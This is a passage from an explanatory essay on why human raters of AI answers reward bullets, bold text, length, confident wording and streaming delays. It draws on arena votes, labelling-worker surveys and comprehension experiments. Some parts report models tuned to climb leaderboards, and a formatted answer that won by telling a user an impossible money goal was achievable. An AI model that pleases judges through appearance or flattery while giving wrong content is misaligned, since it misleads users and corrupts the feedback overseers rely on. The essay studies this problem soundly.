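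The raters had to explain their choices in writing. A language model classified 13.5% of the explanations as discussing how well structured the answers were and 63.7% as discussing how informative they were, so the instructions about formatting may have decided few comparisons. But people don't always know what swayed them, and a rater who liked the look of an answer might write that it was more informative.

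### Raters who skim like users

If raters like headings and bold text because they skim, defenders of formatting can reply that end users skim too. A student in the US told CNTI that when there is too much to take in, they tell the chatbot they have an exam in ten minutes and ask for a simple explanation. A rater who studies every sentence might catch a subtle error near the end but would get little use from headings, so they would be a poor stand-in for that student. Giving raters more time could therefore make their choices less representative of users.

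This is the best reply to the view's critics, but it holds only if raters and users skim for similar reasons. A user usually wants a specific piece of information, such as how long to leave vinegar in a kettle, and headings help them find it. A rater wants a reason to prefer one answer, and may pick the tidier one without looking anything up in either.

Even if a rater represented the user perfectly, a bold heading could cause both of them to miss a safety warning, which would leave the user worse off.

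### Liking an answer and being helped by it

Balepur and colleagues, who found that people did no better with the plans they preferred, also tested what made a plan attractive. They measured five surface features of each plan, such as the number of steps and how many words it shared with the question. Together, these features explained about 12% of the variation in people's preferences for maths plans and 14% for trivia plans. The same features explained 5% of the variation in how much the trivia plans helped, and essentially none for maths.

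One of the maths questions bears on formatting, although bold text and headings were not among the five features. One plan looked well structured, with a series of numbered calculations, and led to the wrong answer. The other was correct but ended with a redundant instruction to round the result. Everyone preferred the wrong plan. A single question proves little about formatting in general, but it shows how the argument from effort can fail, since a layout that makes a plan easy to follow does not help if the plan is wrong.

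Participants in the same experiment preferred plans with fewer steps, which doesn't support the idea that people always want more. Balepur and colleagues also write that training only on what helps people, while ignoring what they prefer, could be paternalistic, like telling someone to eat their vegetables. Lambert's point about enjoyment still holds, but enjoyment is a separate benefit from helping people understand or get things done. Comprehension experiments can test whether formatting improves understanding.

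### Steps and arguments

The kettle is an easy case for bullets, because each step makes sense on its own. Advice often depends on how its parts are connected:

> A boiler under ten years old is worth repairing unless its heat exchanger has cracked, because replacing the exchanger costs nearly as much as a new boiler.

A model that prefers lists might write this instead:

> - **Age:** Repair the boiler if it is under ten years old.
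> - **Heat exchanger:** Replacing this costs nearly as much as a new boiler.

The list is easier to scan, but it drops the point that a cracked heat exchanger overrides the advice about age. A careful writer could keep the "unless" in a bulleted version, but short, separate points make it easy to leave out, and a rater who compares the two answers quickly might not notice the omission.

The formatted Tülu answer has a similar weakness. Its first numbered list mixes parts of the training process, such as human input, with inverse reinforcement learning, which is a separate technique. The numbering and bold labels make them look like the same kind of item.

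The argument from effort therefore supports only formatting that suits the answer, and Wang and colleagues included this limit in their instructions. Arena voters seem to apply it to some extent without being told to, since how much they like tables and bold text varies with the task. But Caoui found that tastes in formatting vary more between people than between questions. His estimates imply that about 44% of people would prefer less bold text on an average question, though this is uncertain because the data contain only about one and a half votes per user or session.

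If voters were mainly judging which layout suited the question, their preferences should vary more between questions than between voters. Larger differences between voters would still fit the view if people differ in what helps them, as they might when one reads on a phone and another already knows the subject. In that case, a model trained on the average vote would still give many people more formatting than they can use.

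## The view that hurried and tired rating produces the preference

Some critics of arenas, and some people who rate answers for a living, say that raters have no use for the answers, lack the time to check them, and pick the one that looks better. If they are right, votes for bullets and bold text reflect the conditions of rating, and models trained on those votes learn habits that a careful reader would not have encouraged.

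### From a long answer to a quick vote

Suppose a rater is comparing two answers of 500 words each. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, reading both takes four minutes. Looking up a date or running a piece of code could take several more. A rater with a five-minute limit can read both answers but check almost nothing, and one with a three-minute limit can't finish reading. A volunteer has no time limit, but gains nothing from spending four minutes on a vote that could take ten seconds.

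A hurried or tired rater still has to choose. Before reading a word, they can see which answer is longer and which has headings or a table, but they can't see a mistake in the third paragraph. The less time they spend, the more their choice depends on what they can see at a glance. This can happen to a conscientious rater too, if they aren't given enough time to do the task properly.

Lack of expertise has a similar effect. A rater who doesn't know the right dose of a drug may not have time to check it, but can see that one answer lists the doses in a neat table.

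Hurry explains why a rater would rely on appearance, but not why the rater would prefer more formatting or more words. A rushed rater might prefer formatting because bullets are quicker to skim, which may help the rater notice more good points. But a longer answer takes more time to read, so hurry should make raters like it less. Hurried raters would prefer long answers only if they also took length as a sign of effort or knowledge, much as Lambert suggests quick judges do.

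### Surge AI's case against LMArena

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, makes the argument most bluntly. In an attack on LMArena, it writes that "random Internet users spend two seconds skimming, then click their favorite". It argues that voters have no incentive to be thoughtful and that the site doesn't remove people who repeatedly miss invented facts. According to Surge, the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard are to write longer answers and add bold headers, bullets and emojis. One of its examples is a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for the site.

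Surge also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of the two votes it describes, the voter chose an answer that placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* at the wrong point in the film. In the other, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

Surge AI cites no measurement for the two-second figure, which looks like a figure of speech. People can read only about eight words in two seconds, so if the figure were literally true, most votes would be nearly useless. In a later post, Surge AI makes a different claim, describing the arena as measuring which answer people prefer in the two seconds *after* they read it.

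The 52% is hard to interpret because Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers could see the original choice or how it counted ties. Without ties, 52% disagreement would mean that the votes had almost no relation to Surge's own judgement, since two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree half the time. By contrast, when the researchers who built the arena asked graduate students to fact-check a random sample of votes, the students agreed with 73% to 83% of them. That check paired a strong model with weaker ones, which may have made the better answer easier to spot, but the gap is large enough that Surge's method still matters.

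Even if the 52% figure is accurate, it would not explain the preference for formatting, because random votes would produce plenty of disagreement without favouring bullets. Surge doesn't report how often the votes it disagreed with went to the more formatted answer or to the longer one, so its audit can't be connected with either preference. It also doesn't describe the layout of the answers in its two examples, and it attributes the cake-pan vote to the winner's confident tone.

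The later post has more relevant examples. A user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer offered a roadmap with headers, bullets and a growth table, while the losing one explained that the goal was impossible. Another user asked for the top five companies to work for, and a long bulleted list with invented rankings beat a correct answer in plain prose. These votes show that a well-formatted answer can win even when it is badly wrong. But the winning answer in the first pair also told the user what they hoped to hear, so it might have won without any bullets. Surge chose the examples, so they don't show how common such votes are.

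### Who benefits from the criticism

Surge would gain commercially if AI companies stopped trusting free votes. According to Reuters' *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (2025), Surge competes with Scale AI in data labelling, the business of supplying human judgements to AI developers. In the later post, Surge launches its own leaderboard, Antidote, on which experts grade answers in their own fields and may spend hours on one response.

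LMArena, which has the opposite interest, argues that its votes are high quality because nobody pays for them, and that its voters include experts whom labelling firms couldn't hire. It gives no measurement of how carefully they vote either.

Surge replies that people visit LMArena to use the best models for free and vote in exchange for that access. But LMArena also lets visitors chat directly with a model of their choice, so they can get free access without comparing answers. Curiosity might better explain careless votes. The site reveals which two models wrote the answers only after the visitor votes, so someone who just wants to know which models they were has a reason to vote quickly.

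Nobody knows how many voters vote carelessly. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal found no study of how the average arena visitor behaves, and concluded that they couldn't estimate the share of careless votes. Instead, they simulated the effect by replacing 10% of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* covers a study in which removing fewer than 0.3% of ratings changed the top-ranked model on most platforms. Broderick, one of the researchers, suggests that some voters may have misclicked or not paid attention, but adds that nobody can know what they were thinking.

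Careless votes can therefore damage a leaderboard without favouring any style. Careful raters also disagree a great deal. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed computer science students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as organisation and reasoning. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of Surge's disagreement with arena voters could likewise have arisen without carelessness.

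### Timers in paid rating

The evidence of hurry is much stronger for paid raters. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report, draws on interviews with six people who worked on Google's AI products through outside firms. Documents they shared set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. The contractors also compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and relevance, and some earned as little as $14 an hour.

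According to the documents, Google also expected little checking. It told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not require "a rigorous fact check" when they judged helpfulness. In a sample answer about Michael Jackson, the guidelines treat a wrong date for one of his films as a minor error. A rater with plenty of time could have followed these rules and still left most facts unchecked, so a longer time limit alone would not have made the ratings depend on accuracy.

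Ed Stackhouse, one of the raters, wrote to Congress that the pace could make Bard a "dangerous" product. He also told Alba that an automated system flagged workers for taking too long, which Google disputed. Google added that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating answers for tone and presentation instead. If so, judging presentation was part of their assignment, as it was for the NVIDIA raters whose instructions ranked formatting third.

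*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers more people. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, which one worker called "the almighty driver". More than half of those who had to meet one said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

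A former worker for the data platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some Outlier projects, a task expired when its maximum time ran out, and the worker was paid nothing for it. Someone 55 minutes into a one-hour task like this has a strong reason to submit whatever judgement they have.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised material they weren't qualified to judge and began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. For a rater who can't follow a medical answer, those parts could include its layout.

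The survey is good evidence that time pressure exists, but not of how common it is among people who compare AI answers. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. Respondents also included content writers, search raters and fact-checkers, and one striking complaint was about having five minutes to review a YouTube video that could last three hours.

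In a more recent account, *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes similar pressure in an online AI training job. The software timed each task, calculated his performance from those times and gave the work to someone else if he went over the time limit. He writes that he had to rush his tasks, which included reviewing AI output, despite being quick with a computer. This is one man's experience with an employer he doesn't name.

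There is less evidence about tiredness. One interviewee in the union's survey described colleagues exhausting themselves to beat the estimated times. The median respondent had only 29 hours of paid data work a week, but more than half had another job, so some may have started rating already tired. None of these figures measures how a rater's choices change over a shift.

Some paid raters may be using AI to make their judgements. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents about people who read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. Several contractors hired for this kind of review reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). If a hurried rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, the data will record the chatbot's formatting preferences as human ones.

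### How a few hurried votes could change a model

A small group of hurried raters could still have a noticeable effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives an example in which 20% of comparisons come from people in an altered state, such as distress, that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. The overall share of comparisons won by that kind of answer then rises from 50% to 53%.

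Collecting more votes doesn't remove the extra three points, because these errors all go in the same direction. If raters share an employer and working conditions, their errors may also be correlated, so their votes provide less information than the same number of independent votes. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

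Training can then enlarge the effect. A reward model that fits the votes exactly would score the favoured answer about 0.12 higher than its rival. In an idealised version of training, the chat model's odds of giving that answer instead of the other are multiplied by:

exp(0.12 / *λ*)

Here *λ* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If *λ* were 0.1, the odds would more than triple. The real effect depends on the training method and on what else the reward model scores highly.

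The formula for careful and careless votes also shows how few hurried votes could explain the preference for bold text. On Compar:IA, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival won about 54.3% of votes between equal models, after adjusting for other formatting. If careful voters split evenly and hurried voters choose the bolder answer 90% of the time, only 11% of votes would have to be hurried to produce the whole advantage. If hurried voters choose it 60% of the time, 43% would have to be. Neither share seems impossible, but the result would be the same if a similar share of voters chose the bolder answer because they found the bold text useful.

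*Rater State Bias* supports its arithmetic better than its psychological claims. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people may see violent or abusive material all day. The paper acknowledges that direct evidence from preference ranking "remains limited". It suggests that strain could carry over when the same workers move between moderation and ranking, or arise during ranking when prompts concern abuse or suicide. The predicted preference for emotional validation should barely appear on neutral questions, so it gives no reason to expect more votes for the bulleted answer about the kettle.

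### Raters without a settled opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues offer a different reason to doubt that ratings reflect real preferences. They draw on decades of survey research which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. Bold headings are designed to stand out, so they might well sway a rater who has no preference between two similar answers, though Ghafouri and colleagues don't test this.

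Their data suggest that careless reading is only part of the problem. In the PRISM ratings, they found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical replies at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as having no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Only four looked like confusion about the task. In one of these, a chatbot had repeated the user's question, and the rater gave it 47 once and 1 another time, which suggests that they hadn't read it properly the first time.

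They also analyzed a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is the closest thing to evidence that unreliable rating produces a bias as well as noise. But part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who gives nearly every prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who answers at random will average about 50. Choosing at random between two answers, by contrast, favors neither.

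Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain all of their findings, because the inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks. If the same is true of people comparing AI answers, longer time limits and better screening would solve only part of the problem, because an attentive rater with no strong opinion might still choose an answer for its headings.

### From bad conditions to votes for bullets

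None of these accounts of paid work records which answers the hurried raters chose. A worker with five minutes for an essay might prefer the version with headings, but might also pick the shorter one or always click on the left. Workers can also avoid the task. In the union's survey, more than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped or escalated a task because the estimated time was too short. If raters skip the longest pairs, the remaining votes on long answers will come disproportionately from people who had the time or patience to read them.

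The timers apply to paid raters, but the best measurements of the preference for formatting come from arena volunteers, who have no deadline or quota. Google's three-minute limits therefore can't explain votes on Chatbot Arena. Fatigue can't explain much of the preference on Showdown either, because most people there voted only a few times.

For volunteers, having nothing at stake is a more plausible cause of the preference than being rushed or tired. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that people who ask a question just to compare models may be fooled by a polished answer, while people trying to debug code will choose the model that solves the problem fastest. Spending longer on the vote may make little difference, since a voter with no reason to run the code could study two answers for ten minutes without discovering that one of them fails. Showdown tests this only in part, because its users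 were having their own conversations but had to choose an answer before trying it.

An experiment that varied the time limit would need to measure preferences for formatting and length separately, because hurried raters have a reason to dislike long answers. Surge could provide some indirect evidence by publishing how strongly its Antidote experts favour formatted answers compared with arena voters. But those experts also know the subject, and often know how the problem turned out, so a weaker preference for formatting among them would not show that time was the cause.

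## The view that readers infer quality from appearance

A rater who spends a whole afternoon comparing the two kettle answers may still not know whether an hour is the right time to leave vinegar in a kettle. They could look it up, but then they would have to decide whether to trust the page they found. Eventually they have to rely on signs that the writer knew the subject, and they may take a clear heading followed by tidy steps as one of those signs.

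If this explains the preference for formatting, rested and unhurried raters should have it too, even when the formatting does nothing for them.

Asking readers which answer is more accurate can help to separate this explanation from the view that formatting is useful. The two kettle answers give the same facts, so a reader who only finds bullets handy should call the bulleted answer easier to use but no more accurate. If a reader calls it more accurate, they are judging the facts by the layout. Researchers have run similar tests on an answer's length, its tone and the way it arrives on the screen.

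### Cues and ease of reading

Psychologists describe this kind of judgement with the *lens model*, in which a person infers a quality they can't observe from *cues* that they can. With an AI answer, the quality might be accuracy, and the cues might include length, headings and confident wording.

Two things determine how well this works: how strongly the reader relies on a cue, and how well the cue predicts the quality. With a single cue, and no other link between judgement and quality, the arithmetic is simple:

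correlation of judgement with quality = (correlation of judgement with cue) × (correlation of cue with quality)

Suppose a reader's ratings are related to accuracy only through formatting. If the ratings correlate with formatting at 0.6, and formatting correlates with accuracy at 0.5, then the ratings correlate with accuracy at 0.3. If formatting stops predicting accuracy, the ratings also stop predicting it, even though the reader judges answers the same way as before.

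Readers use many cues at once. Researchers estimate the weight of each cue by fitting a formula to many judgements, much as style control does with votes. When people describe how much weight they give each cue, they are only partly right.

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which someone takes in a text. Text that is easier to take in tends to seem better whatever it says, even if the reader doesn't infer that a well-organised writer probably knows the subject. This effect could explain a preference for bullets and headings, but a preference for length probably depends on readers taking length as a sign of effort or knowledge.

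### What people rewarded in PRISM

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, apply the lens model to PRISM, the ratings dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores. PRISM participants first said how much they valued qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity in an AI's answers. They then wrote prompts, received answers from up to four models at a time and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The reanalysis covers 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people.

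The researchers measured twelve features of each answer's text. They designed seven to approximate the qualities in the survey. For example, they counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words to approximate "factual and informative". The survey hadn't asked about the other five, which were length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers.

Among answers to the same prompt, after adjusting for which model wrote each one, answers one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points. Answers with a count of lists, headings and bold lines one standard deviation higher received 1.93 more points. Of the seven designed measures, relevance to the prompt had the largest association, at 3.69 points, and cautious phrases had almost none.

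Five features that the survey never mentioned predicted ratings at least as well as seven text measures designed to capture the qualities people said they valued. The model's identity and the answer's position on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven measures raised this to 22.6%, while adding the five features instead raised it to 23.1%. A count of numbers and capital letters is a very rough measure of factuality, so this doesn't mean that people care more about length than about facts.

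Hurry and fatigue don't obviously explain these ratings. The median answer had 57 words, so someone could read four in about a minute, and the median participant held only six conversations. But the participants were paid crowdworkers, and some may have skimmed anyway.

After each conversation, participants also rated the answer they had chosen on each quality. They tended to rate longer answers as more factual and informative (a standardised association of 0.09). The count of numbers and capitalised words had an association of only 0.01. Participants also tended to rate answers with more lists and headings as more helpful (0.07) and more creative (0.06).

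These associations are weak and have more than one explanation. The survey combined "factual" and "informative" in one question, and a longer answer may well be more informative without being more accurate. Participants may also have found the answers with lists more helpful because the lists helped them. And since they gave these ratings after choosing, they may have given high ratings on every quality to an answer they already liked.

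### Three ways of measuring a quality

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to answers that had more of it. The result depended on how the researchers measured the quality. The table shows how much more a one-standard-deviation increase in a quality raised people's ratings when its importance to them, relative to the other qualities, was one standard deviation higher. The figures are in rating points, averaged over seven qualities.

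| Measure of the quality | Extra points |
|---|---|
| One designed text measure, such as numbers and capitalised words for factuality | 0.00 |
| A mix of all twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted what participants perceived | 0.33 |
| Other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

People who especially valued factuality gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people perceived as factual. This association disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with people's perceptions of a different quality, so it wasn't just a liking for generally good models. However, people who valued factuality didn't give extra credit to answers full of names and numbers.

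So what people say they value does affect their ratings, but through an impression of the answer that simple text measures capture badly. The difference between the top and bottom rows of the table is statistically clear, but the middle row isn't reliably different from either. The third measure may also do better partly because it averages many people's perceptions, which removes noise.

A rater in PRISM could therefore have sincerely looked for the most factual answer and picked a longer one because it seemed more factual. The reanalysis didn't check the facts, so it leaves open whether that impression was wrong.

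Asking raters for their reasons probably wouldn't reveal that they had inferred quality from appearance. PRISM's participants said how much each quality had mattered to their choice. The importance they gave a quality had an association of 0.55 with how well they thought the answer did on it, but only 0.026 with how much longer the answer was than the others and 0.003 with how many more lists and headings it had. People who had asked for shorter answers did reward length less, but a rater swayed by length might still honestly report choosing the more informative answer. This makes it harder to interpret written explanations like those in NVIDIA's data, where raters mentioned information far more often than structure.

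### Judging the same text by how it arrives

Showdown's users preferred answers that loaded slowly, and Scale AI suggested that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. The preference fits that explanation, because a wait doesn't make an answer easier to read and should annoy someone in a hurry.

But slow answers on Showdown may also have been better. Some models are slow because they reason before they reply, and Scale AI found that this reasoning helped Anthropic's Claude models on harder questions. Style control could count some of those wins as an effect of the wait, because each model has a single score for easy and hard questions.

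An experiment can avoid this problem by adding the delay artificially. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks. The software held back the first word of every answer for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group. On a seven-point scale, people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The 2-second group also found the answers slightly less useful than the 9-second group did.

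Participants reported little time pressure, with group averages between 26 and 35 out of 100. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, while 45% said it made little or no difference to them. The delay had a small effect on ratings, even though it gave no information about the text.

A natural experiment on Compar:IA, the French government's arena, found a much larger effect. From March 2026, when a model received an opening question it had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to generate a new answer or reuse a stored one to save money. Visitors could watch a new answer being written, but a stored one filled its side of the screen almost at once.

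Chen, Zhu and Zheng, who also reanalysed PRISM, found in *Worth the Wait?* (2026) that stored answers, which appeared all at once, were 25.8 percentage points less likely to win a decisive vote than new answers to the same question, which visitors watched being written. They also compared 265 texts that had received decisive votes both ways. On average, a text won 57% of these votes when visitors watched it being written and 29% when it appeared all at once. Visitors were 12 percentage points more likely to call the same text superficial when it appeared all at once, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

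The words, length and formatting were identical, so the text can't have become less accurate. The visitors were also volunteers with no deadline. Their complaints about superficial or incorrect answers must have come partly from something other than the content.

Voters may have penalized answers that appeared all at once because they found gradual text easier to follow, rather than because they inferred something about effort. Chen and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. Many of the repeated questions were also very simple, such as asking for the capital of France, which left voters little else to compare. But the penalty was larger for longer answers, rising from 19 points for answers under 300 characters to 48 for the longest group.

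The same study casts doubt on the idea that people give credit for waiting itself. Busy servers sometimes wrote answers more slowly while visitors watched, and these answers did no better in the vote. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points when the wait doubled. People may still give credit for visible work or for a pause before the first word.

In some settings, a delay makes a bad impression. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that people found virtual agents less competent when they replied more slowly. The impression that formatting gives could also depend on the setting. Bullets may make advice about a kettle look careful, but they may make a letter of condolence seem written without much thought.

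### Confident wording and deliberate errors

Earlier experiments had shown that people can pay attention and still miss errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or as if they were very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in the answers, while other groups rated their quality and assertiveness. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

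The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The share of ordinary answers they marked as containing a factual error was 16.2 percentage points lower than the researchers' figure. The gap grew to 22.3 points for assertive answers and shrank to 5.3 for cautious ones. The crowdworkers found factual errors more often in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found the opposite.

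Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. Sounding confident may have raised an answer's rating, or raters may have found better answers more assertive.

Inattention doesn't explain the missed errors well. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers to a different question, and crowdworkers rated them below the other answer more than 97% of the time. But noticing that an answer is about the wrong subject takes much less work than checking its facts. The crowdworkers also marked these answers as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have let a bad impression affect their judgement of the details.

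The researchers' own checks are an imperfect standard because the researchers knew what they were studying. The instructions also changed the length of the answers, not just their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for factual mistakes.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) controlled the errors more directly. They had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to 40 general questions and edited the answers by hand where needed. Some answers were correct, some contained invented names or wrong numbers, and some gave absurd advice. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50, so the experiment tested length but not formatting.

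The 377 crowd workers judged 5,280 pairs. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, which is less than half the time it takes to read two 100-word answers. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the pairs and spent about two minutes on each. All 20 had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

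The results are in Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

The crowd's ratings imply that a long answer with several major errors would beat a short correct one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. By the experts' ratings, the short correct answer would win about 69% of the time. But the experts' ratings also imply that a long answer with one minor error would beat a short correct one about 65% of the time. The experts read more carefully and caught the major errors, but they still preferred longer answers.

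That preference could be reasonable, since an answer with twice as much advice and one invented name may be more useful than a short one with no mistakes. But Wu and Aji also asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language, and the accuracy ratings are harder to defend. The long and short correct answers contained no factual errors, yet the accuracy ratings alone imply that the long one would win about 63% of the time with the crowd and 69% with the experts. This comparison is close to the test with the kettle answers. People seem to have judged the longer text as more accurate partly because it was longer or more detailed.

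Raters do penalise severe errors. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, analysed older Chatbot Arena votes, using GPT-4-Turbo to label the errors. Other things being equal, an answer with fewer severe errors had about a 63% chance of winning. Having fewer minor errors made no difference (49%). Voters also disliked answers that admitted the model's limits, which may be honest but makes an answer look weak.

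### When appearance is a fair guide

Judging by appearance is sensible when better answers tend to look better. Suppose 80 of 100 good answers have headings, and 40 of 100 poor ones do. An answer with headings then has a two-in-three chance of being good, so a reader who knows nothing else about the answers is right to prefer it to one without.

Some cues do indicate quality. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, answers with more complex language contained fewer factual errors, but crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors barely changed with complexity. The crowdworkers relied instead on how confident an answer sounded, which misled them.

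A cue can also be a better guide to some qualities than to others. Length may be a reasonable sign that an answer covers more of the subject, but it is a worse sign that everything in the answer is true, because each extra claim could be wrong.

Formatting becomes a less reliable sign of quality when models learn to format poor answers like good ones. A person usually has to understand the parts of an explanation before dividing it under headings, but a model can add headings to a confused explanation as easily as to a clear one. If 95 of 100 good answers and 95 of 100 poor ones have headings, then headings are no evidence of quality. Readers may still trust them, because the answers look the same as before. Training on votes could encourage models to add headings regardless of quality.

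Readers can see citations at a glance but have to open the source to find out whether it supports the claim, so they may reward citations without checking them. *Search Arena* (2025) studied votes on answers produced with web search and found that voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. In its version of the Bradley–Terry model, irrelevant citations had a coefficient of 0.27, and citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29.

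On *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, voters preferred citations that were relevant and supported the claims. Length also had a smaller coefficient there than on Search Arena (0.141 compared with 0.33). People who ask about scientific papers may know the field well enough to recognise a bad citation, or care enough to open it. If knowledge explains the difference, giving other raters more time will help only when they can use it to check the answer's claims.

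## Whether formatting improves understanding when the content is the same

Readers can trust a tidy answer too much and still understand it better because of its layout. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that LMSYS's analysis of arena votes couldn't establish whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. A comprehension test, however, measures understanding directly. In the simplest kind of test, one group reads plain prose, another reads the same facts under headings or in a table, and both answer the same questions.

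### Five versions of one website

In 1997 John Morkes and Nielsen made five versions of a website about Nebraska and had people do the same tasks on them. The control version read like an advertisement. One paragraph described the state's attractions in promotional language, then listed six of them in a single sentence with visitor numbers in brackets. The *scannable* version kept the same words but gave each attraction its own bullet, and its usability score was 47% higher than the control version's.

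Only that version tests formatting alone. Two others changed the wording. One halved the length and scored 58% higher, and the other removed the boasts and scored 27% higher. The last version made all three changes and scored 124% higher, so that gain can't be attributed to layout alone.

The usability score also combined four measures of performance (how long tasks took, how many errors people made, how much they remembered and how well they grasped the site's structure) with their satisfaction with the site. If the five parts counted equally, a 47% higher score could come from improving every part by 47%, or from improving the four performance measures by 30% and satisfaction by 115%. Nielsen's article doesn't break the figure down, so readers can't tell how much of the gain was in performance.

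The content also suited bullets unusually well because it was already a list of six attractions and their visitor numbers. Someone looking for one park's figure can find it faster when each park has its own line. Bullets may also have helped people skip the boasting, which Nielsen thought slowed them down. The result is decent evidence that bullets make a list easier to use, but not much evidence that they help with explanations or advice.

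### Headings and bold text in learning materials

Education researchers have studied formatting for longer, as part of their work on *signalling*, which means using cues such as headings and bold text to show readers what matters in a text, or how it fits together, without adding content. Schneider, Beege, Nebel and Rey (2018) combined 103 studies published between 1970 and 2016, with 12,201 participants in total. Clearing House Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018), which summarises their meta-analysis in German for teachers, gives the effects as *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

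A more intuitive figure is the chance that a randomly chosen reader of the signalled version outscores a randomly chosen reader of the plain one. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, that chance is:

P(signalled reader scores higher) = Φ(*g* / √2)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If signals make no difference, *g* is 0 and the chance is 50%.

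Signals improved retention, meaning how much people remembered, with a *g* of 0.53. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw signals has a 65% chance of remembering more than one who didn't. For transfer, meaning how well people applied what they had learned to new problems, *g* was 0.33, and the chance of doing better was 59%. Signals also reduced the mental effort of learning (*g* = 0.25) and slightly raised motivation (*g* = 0.13).

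The table shows how the effect varied, with the number of comparisons behind each figure in brackets.

| Studies included | Retention (*g*) | Transfer (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53 (139) | 0.33 (70) |
| Headings, bold words and similar aids in text | 0.71 (57) | 0.35 (9) |
| Learners with little prior knowledge | 0.42 (37) | 0.39 (22) |
| Learners with more prior knowledge | 0.67 (20) | 0.55 (16) |
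| Material sets the pace | 0.57 (57) | 0.38 (37) |
| Learner sets the pace | 0.53 (76) | 0.30 (29) |
| Physics | 0.43 (36) | 0.44 (23) |
| Mathematics | 0.08 (9) | −0.03 (9) |

The second row is the most relevant to AI answers. Its retention effect of 0.71 is substantial. It means that someone who read the text with headings or bold words would outscore someone who read it without them about 69% of the time. The evidence on transfer is more limited, with only nine comparisons.

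Signals had no measurable effect in mathematics. Schneider and colleagues suggest that this is because mathematical material contains little text and is very abstract. On Compar:IA, bold text also had no clear association with winning votes on mathematics questions. This fits the idea that voters reward formatting where it is useful, but a match in one subject is weak evidence for it.

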